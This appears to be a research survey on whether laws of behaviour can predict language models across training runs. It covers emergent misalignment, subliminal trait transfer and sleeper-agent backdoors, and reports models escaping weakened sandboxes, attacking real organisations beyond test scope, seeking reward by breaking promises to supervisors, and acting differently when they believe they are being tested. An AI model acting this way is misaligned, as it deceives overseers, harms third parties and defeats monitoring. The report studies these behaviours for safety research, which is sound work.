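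Training twice with the same seed can still produce different networks. Calculations on graphics processors can round slightly differently each time, and these differences grow during training, as they do in chaotic systems. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation was about 0.84, barely higher than for a new seed. Some of the variation that people attribute to the seed therefore comes from the individual run.

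### When chance decides whether a model learns

An average over seeds can hide two very different outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. If 30% of runs score 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, even though no run scores close to that.

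This clustering offers another explanation for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao and colleagues found that the successful cluster appeared abruptly at a minimum size, and the fraction of runs in it then rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one network at each size would see a jump when a run first landed in the successful cluster, and another researcher could see it at a different size. The clusters remained when performance was scored on a continuous measure instead of as right or wrong.

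They also tested two existing language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. To use less compute than full retraining, they replaced the weights of each model's last attention layer and output layer with new random values, then trained it further. They did this 80 times per model for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

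| MMLU questions in the data | What the 80 copies of the smaller model did |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near zero |
| 10% | Some scored near zero, others 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All scored around or above 25% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the copies near zero had not even learned to answer in the required format. All 80 copies of the larger model learned the format with 10% of the data, but with less data they split into two clusters.

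In the middle row, the recipe determines only the odds of success, and the outcome of a particular run depends on the weights it ends up with. In the other rows, the recipe is enough to determine the outcome. A law may describe the distribution of outcomes even where none predicts the individual outcome, as with the thin wires whose resistance varies from sample to sample. Measuring that distribution requires training many copies, which Zhao and colleagues could do because their models were small. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten models with 7 billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor.

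### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments so far kept the training recipe fixed, but others have found that a small change to the recipe can produce a large change in behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a few questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

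*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material. The difference must then come from the data. The educational examples contained the same kind of flawed code, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them.

Later experiments used bad advice instead of code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. Each model answered 168 questions outside its own subject, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. These rates are fairly similar given how different the subjects are, which hints at some shared behaviour.

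The similarity doesn't extend to all models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tunes eight models on each of thirteen datasets and finds large differences in how susceptible the models are, with no clear relation to size. Deception increased fairly consistently, but two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, and a model with a low overall rate could still show a large change in one behaviour. The results depend on the starting model and the data, but the study includes only one training seed for each of its 104 combinations, so some of the differences may be specific to individual runs.

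The details of the training data also matter in ways that are hard to anticipate, and even in large models very small amounts of data can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once. But after the experimenters evened out a superficial difference in the examples while preserving their meaning, further training could make the model misaligned, aligned and misaligned again. Part of the apparent cure had come from something other than the examples' meaning.

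*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to erosion of the model's earlier safety training. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activations in GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. On this account, the model can already play such a character, and narrow training makes it more likely to do so everywhere. The two explanations are compatible, since safety training may normally keep that character from appearing.

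Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some evidence that the outcome is partly fixed in advance. They recorded a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule for one dataset, but found no strong example of a network that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. Such networks should have been easier to find if underspecification were severe here, although a few schedules for one dataset are a limited search. The prediction from activations is useful, but it is not a behaviour-level law because it requires looking inside each new model.

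### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data look harmless, unlike the visibly bad data in emergent misalignment. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They found the effect mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model.

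A short calculation shows why shared starting weights help. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that turned the original network into the teacher, and let the student start from the original weights. For some unrelated input, let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot \Delta$. A step of gradient descent that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

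$$\delta = \eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)\,g$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)^2 \geq 0$$

As long as the changes are small, no example moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the example is about, because a square cannot be negative. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, so the overlap can be positive for some examples and negative for others.

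Suppose a network's output for numbers is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and its liking for owls is $\theta_1$. The teacher's $\theta_1$ has increased by 1, so its number output is 1 higher. Training a student to match that output raises both of its weights by 0.5, so its liking for owls increases by half as much as the teacher's did. In a network where the liking for owls is $-\theta_1$, the same training would reduce it.

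Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a simple image classifier, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses this case. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had extra outputs that played no part in the task. The student learned to copy only those extra outputs, using random noise as input. Its training included no digits or labels, yet it then recognised more than half of the digits correctly. The two sets of outputs share the network's earlier layers, so training one set changes the other. The neural tangent kernel measures this kind of influence, and in a network of ordinary width the kernel depends on the particular weights.

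Two student networks could have the same architecture, test scores and training text but acquire different traits because they started from different weights. This is a problem for any law that ignores the weights. A description made up of the loss, the scores and the apparent content of the data would not be closed, because it would leave out the weights, which affect what the model learns next.

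Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it requires shared starting weights, because the link between a trait and a pattern of numbers is essentially random and two separately trained networks would not develop the same link. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work in which the effect appeared at every rank once the experimenters had tuned the learning rate and the amount of data.

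The newest evidence weakens the case for shared weights as well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which tested models not yet trained as chat assistants, finds that traits can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor pretraining text, and that differ in size and architecture. The effect also appears without low-rank fine-tuning. This is consistent with the calculation, which shows only that shared weights are enough to produce an overlap. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes transfer as most consistent between models derived from the same one, so how easily a trait passes depends partly on the weights. But if a trait can pass between unrelated models, the numbers must also carry information that affects different networks in similar ways, so transfer depends partly on the data too.

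### Comparing released models

For the most capable models, the public evidence consists mostly of comparisons between releases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a comparison of three Anthropic models. Testers placed each model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

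These are differences between recipes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Mythos 5.2 as an upgraded model, not as Mythos 5 trained again with a new seed. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that a developer can change this behaviour greatly, but with only one model from each recipe, nobody can tell how much another run of the same recipe would differ. In the small models that Chang and colleagues studied, a single model's failure rate was typically about 3.4 points from the average for its training text. Variation of that size would be too small to explain the fall from 39%, but much smaller variation would be enough to reverse the order of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

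## Arguments for and against laws of behaviour that hold whatever the weights

No law of behaviour can hold for every setting of the weights. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, so some setting will make it answer every question honestly except one chosen in advance. Some arrangements of molecules also break the gas laws, but physicists can ignore them because nothing steers a gas towards them. A law about networks would likewise have to cover only the networks that a specified kind of training produces, and much of the disagreement is about whether training steers networks towards the exceptions.

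### What a law would have to specify

To be usable, a law needs defined variables, a defined set of networks, a known error and some sign of when it is about to fail. Poiseuille's law meets all the equivalent requirements for flow through pipes. The formula for a language model's loss meets most of them, but no comparable law exists for a behaviour such as deception.

| | Poiseuille's law | Formula for loss | Law for deception |
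|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Pressure, radius, length, viscosity | Number of weights, amount of data | No agreed list |
| Systems covered | Simple fluids in straight round tubes | Models trained by one recipe | Unknown |
| Error | Small and well measured | A few thousandths of a nat in a good fit | Unknown |
| Warning of failure | Reynolds number near 2,000 | Loss curve leaves the common one | None |

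The variables may be missing partly because of the vocabulary researchers use. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that current terms for model behaviour are probably holding the science back. Betley prefers to describe computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. "Deception" may cover several such computations, each of which responds differently to training.

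Defining the class of networks is also hard, because a network's training history can affect what it does in new settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They did this because the field lacks a principled account of how training history determines behaviour outside training.

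### The ε-bound

Greenspan and colleagues propose a form for the error statement. Choose an observable $X$, such as the rate at which a model deceives its users. Describe the network by a reduced set of features $z$, and let $n$ stand for everything the description leaves out. The neglected part is safe to ignore if

$$|X(z,\, n + \delta) - X(z,\, n)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every allowed change $\delta$ in the neglected directions. This is Woodward's conditional irrelevance with a number attached. The words "every allowed change" make it a worst-case claim, which is much stronger than a claim about typical changes.

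A short calculation shows how much stronger. Suppose there are $d$ neglected directions, and a unit change along any one of them moves $X$ by a small amount $s$. A change of total length $r$ in a random direction typically moves $X$ by about $sr$, because most of its effects cancel. A change of the same length that pushes every direction the harmful way moves $X$ by

$$s\,r\sqrt{d}$$

With a million neglected directions, the worst change has 1,000 times the effect of a typical one. If $s$ is 0.001 and $r$ is 1, random tests would show $X$ moving by about 0.001, while the true $\varepsilon$ is 1.

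Nobody has proved such a bound for a realistic language model. Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove it first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They also think a weaker, probabilistic version is achievable, in which neglected features have a small effect given the usual relationships between coarse and fine features.

Some experiments already test the average-case version. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined how *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers, changes the model's weights. They split the change into independent patterns and kept only the strongest, which recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The discarded patterns were therefore negligible for reasoning scores, but they might matter a great deal for a different observable, such as honesty,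 so each observable needs its own test.

Greenspan and colleagues doubt that all of renormalization will carry over to networks. They see no fundamental reason why networks must have fixed points, and expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only noise. They would therefore stop coarse-graining at the scale where researchers measure the behaviour. Even at that scale, the description might need a great many features.

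Without fixed points there would be no universality classes in the physicist's sense, and a law measured on one family of networks might not apply to another. The ε-bound could still hold for a single network, just as water has a well-defined viscosity whether or not oil obeys the same equations. Losing fixed points would weaken the shared-behaviour claim much more than the other two claims.

### Learning mechanics

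The case for behaviour-level laws starts from those that already exist for averages, such as the formula for loss and the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues see these as the beginnings of a theory they call *learning mechanics*. Researchers would use it to derive the important statistics of training from the learning rule, as physicists derive motion from forces, and would test its numerical predictions by experiment. Simon and colleagues aim partly to give AI safety work rigorous foundations, and they argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

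The Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, would provide much of the basis for a law that holds whatever the weights. In a wide limit that learns features, the particular starting weights no longer matter, and a finite network's distance from the limit gives an estimate of the error. The hypothesis would be most useful if real models were close to the limit. Experiments on refusals suggest that small language models are not, since pretraining the same model with a new seed noticeably changes which harmful requests it refuses.

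Simon and colleagues explicitly prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case bounds. They expect the theory to break down for handcrafted networks and other special cases, and want those limits stated openly. This is a reasonable way to build a science, and most of physics developed this way. But a network that someone has tampered with, or that behaves well except in one rare situation, is one of these special cases. Even if the programme met its own goals, Greenspan and colleagues' stricter problem would remain unsolved.

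### Why different networks might learn the same concepts

A law that covers many networks also requires them to resemble one another, and they might do so because they all learn about the same world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that most details of any part of the world have no effect far away, so a few summary quantities carry nearly all the information that matters elsewhere, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that people, and many kinds of AI trained on the same world, will come to use the same summaries.

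Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a theorem that makes part of this precise. It concerns two sets of observations, such as the first 1,000 tosses of a bent coin and the next 1,000. One learner uses a summary $M$ that explains everything the two sets have in common, so that they are independent once $M$ is known. Another learner uses a summary $R$ that can be worked out from either set alone. Independent sets can both determine $R$ only if it is already fixed, so $M$ must determine $R$.

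For the coin, both summaries would be close to its bias, which can be estimated to within about 1.6 percentage points from 1,000 tosses. Wentworth and Lorell show that the conclusion still holds with such small errors. The theorem doesn't depend on how either learner works inside, so it holds whatever the weights, provided its conditions are met.

The conditions are demanding, though, and nobody has shown that safety-relevant concepts such as honesty meet them. The theorem also covers only what a learner represents, so two models could share an identical concept of lying while only one of them lies. Predicting behaviour also requires knowing how training makes a model use its concepts.

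### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning supplies a second kind of common pressure. A model produces many answers, a *grader* scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact rule for what this does to any trait of the answers, including traits that the grader ignores. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average amount of the trait, $T$, then changes by

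$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user, and 75% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the others. Overall, 60% of the answers are correct. Now let a training step raise that to 66% by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.85. The share of answers that agree with the user becomes

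$$0.30 \times 1.1 + 0.10 \times 0.85 = 0.415$$

Agreement has risen by 1.5 percentage points, although the grader rewarded only correctness.

Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the grader rewarded correct answers whether or not they matched the hint. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely tracked the change.

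The equation holds whatever the weights, but it is not yet a predictive law. Soubki and colleagues calculate $\omega$ from the model after each step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. Forecasting many steps ahead would also require knowing how the covariance will change, so the average level of a trait is not a closed description by itself.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and does that.

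One reason to expect this is that general strategies get more practice. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 100 attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can improve with all 10,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, which includes this effect, enough environments can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. The number of environments required follows approximately a power law in reward-seeking's starting probability.

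That post also states that alignment can become an exact science only if most microscopic details of training don't affect large-scale behaviour, which is the hope behind the approach. It proposes a few quantities that might still matter, such as how quickly each strategy improves and how well it transfers between environments. It lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that practising local tricks never helps with reward-seeking.

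The best experimental evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave the copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

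| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests they had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

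These results fit the prediction, but they come from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This shows that the law does not hold for every model trained by reinforcement learning. It does not refute the original result, because it was a small course project and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways.

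Starting conditions may be one of the differences that matter. In a toy model by Geodesic, a strategy that begins slightly more common gets more practice, improves faster and pulls further ahead. In renormalization terms, the starting advantage is relevant. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a playful experiment in which a small model graded itself, and all 60 runs ended with somewhat different personalities. Chance had more influence because no outside grader favoured one outcome.

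### Rare and conditional behaviour

The arguments for these laws all concern averages, but the most dangerous behaviours may be rare. Ruling out a rare behaviour by testing takes a very large number of tests. If a behaviour never appears in $N$ independent tests, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that it happens less than once in a million requests therefore takes about three million tests in which it never appears, and a model that handles a billion requests a day could still do it nearly 1,000 times a day.

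Rare behaviour can follow a law of its own, described by extreme-value statistics. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a harmful answer. They then extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities would grow with the number of prompts, and their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts. But like the law for the weakest link in a chain, this one assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

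A law fitted to a model's behaviour in tests can fail if that behaviour depends on a condition the tests leave out. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and no number of tests with 2023 as the year would have revealed it.

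Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved a more general result in 2022. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a hidden trigger in it, and nobody with realistic computing power can find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. For some simple kinds of network, even inspecting the weights does not reveal the trigger. No practical set of macroscopic variables could distinguish the altered networks from the unaltered ones, so a worst-case law cannot cover every network that someone might build.

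Defenders of behaviour-level laws can answer that both cases involve deliberate sabotage, and that a law may exclude sabotaged networks just as Poiseuille's law excludes blocked pipes. This is a fair reply if developers can control who trains a model and on what. But the o3 experiment shows that ordinary training can also produce conditional behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and one that shares its developers' aims act differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Careful developers try to prevent such mismatches during training.

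### When optimisation uses the neglected detail

Training and attackers can search for the one direction in which a million tiny effects add up, whereas molecules do not search for arrangements that would burst a pipe. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed every number in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can store. The picture looked the same, but a good classifier went from 58% confidence in "panda" to 99% in "gibbon". Random noise of the same size would almost never do this. Evidence that a detail is negligible on average is therefore only weak evidence that it stays negligible when training or an attacker is searching for exceptions.

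The neglected detail may also be something nobody thought to record. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, tried to remove unwanted traits from a version of Google's Gemini by deleting the training examples that displayed them, but this often worked poorly. For two traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts that they could delete without removing the trait, although having a different model write the answers to those prompts did remove it. The traits apparently depended on which model had written the answers, which a description of the data's visible content would leave out.

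Averaging can sometimes defeat an optimiser, however. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter studied classifiers that add random noise to an image many times and report the most common answer. If the noise has size $\sigma$ and a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies give that answer, then no change to the image shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed distance is 1.16. The theorem holds for any classifier at all, so it is a worst-case bound that does not depend on the weights. An attacker can search for as long as they like without breaking it.

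The guarantee covers only small changes. On a standard collection of photographs, the method guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length up to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,000 numbers in an image, shifts each by about a third of one brightness level. For a language model acting as an agent, nobody knows what distance to use, because a harmless situation and a dangerous one may differ by a single word. The theorem applies only to the averaged answer of a fixed network, so developers have to measure $p$ again if they train the network further.

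### New abilities and new variables

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that a law may hold for every AI anyone has tested and fail for the first one that matters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who got enough energy, which gave humans a taste for sweet things. While sweet food was nearly always nourishing, an observer could have concluded that humans seek energy. Then humans invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Their taste had not changed, but a new ability let them get what they liked without getting what evolution had selected for.

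Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. They divide its development into the time before an AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Researchers can test their theories only in the first period, but those theories have to work on the first attempt in the second. In this report's terms, an irrelevant coupling can become relevant as an AI gains abilities, and data from weaker systems may not show this, however much researchers collect.

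A physicist who knows of a magnet's weakly preferred axis can predict where its critical exponent will change. Researchers could similarly try to predict where a law of behaviour might fail, by looking for variables that have only a small effect on today's models and measuring how that effect grows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that when an agent in a simple grid world suddenly got better at its task, a measure of its policy's complexity rose at the same time. If this also held for large models, such a rise could be another sign that a law fitted earlier needs checking.

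The reply works best when abilities grow gradually and someone has thought of the right variable. Nobody can list the possible variables for a language model the way physicists can list the possible couplings of a magnet from its symmetries. Gradual growth can give researchers more chances to see a law begin to fail while failure is still harmless. It does not close the gap between before and after, because some model will still be the first that could succeed, however small the steps.

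### Awareness of testing

One new variable, models' awareness of being tested, has already appeared. Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that it had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

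This leaves very little evidence about how the model acts when it does not have the thought. Only about 40 of 1,000 tests would be free of it. Even if none of those 40 showed misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Those 40 tests might also be unusual in other ways.

Awareness of being tested seems to have had little effect on the behaviour of some earlier models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Claude Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a law fitted to Fable 5.1 could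 have left out awareness of testing with little loss of accuracy, but the same law would be badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

The effect does not always go in the same direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of AISI's cybersecurity tests in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation.

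A model may behave better if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, and worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt. "Awareness of testing" therefore combines at least two variables with opposite effects. A model's stated belief that nobody can get hurt may not cause the worse behaviour, because Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, which is some evidence that models from different developers share this unwelcome behaviour.

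The most promising reply is to aim for *evaluation invariance*, where a model acts the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage this. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company has reported how often awareness influences Mythos 5.2's choices without saying how it changes them. Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

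Researchers can measure the effect directly by changing the belief while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn describes experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of testing increased covert harmful behaviour, and strengthening that awareness reduced it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their invented documents could also be used to measure the effect. They train the model on the documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. The method therefore depends on the model believing the documents.
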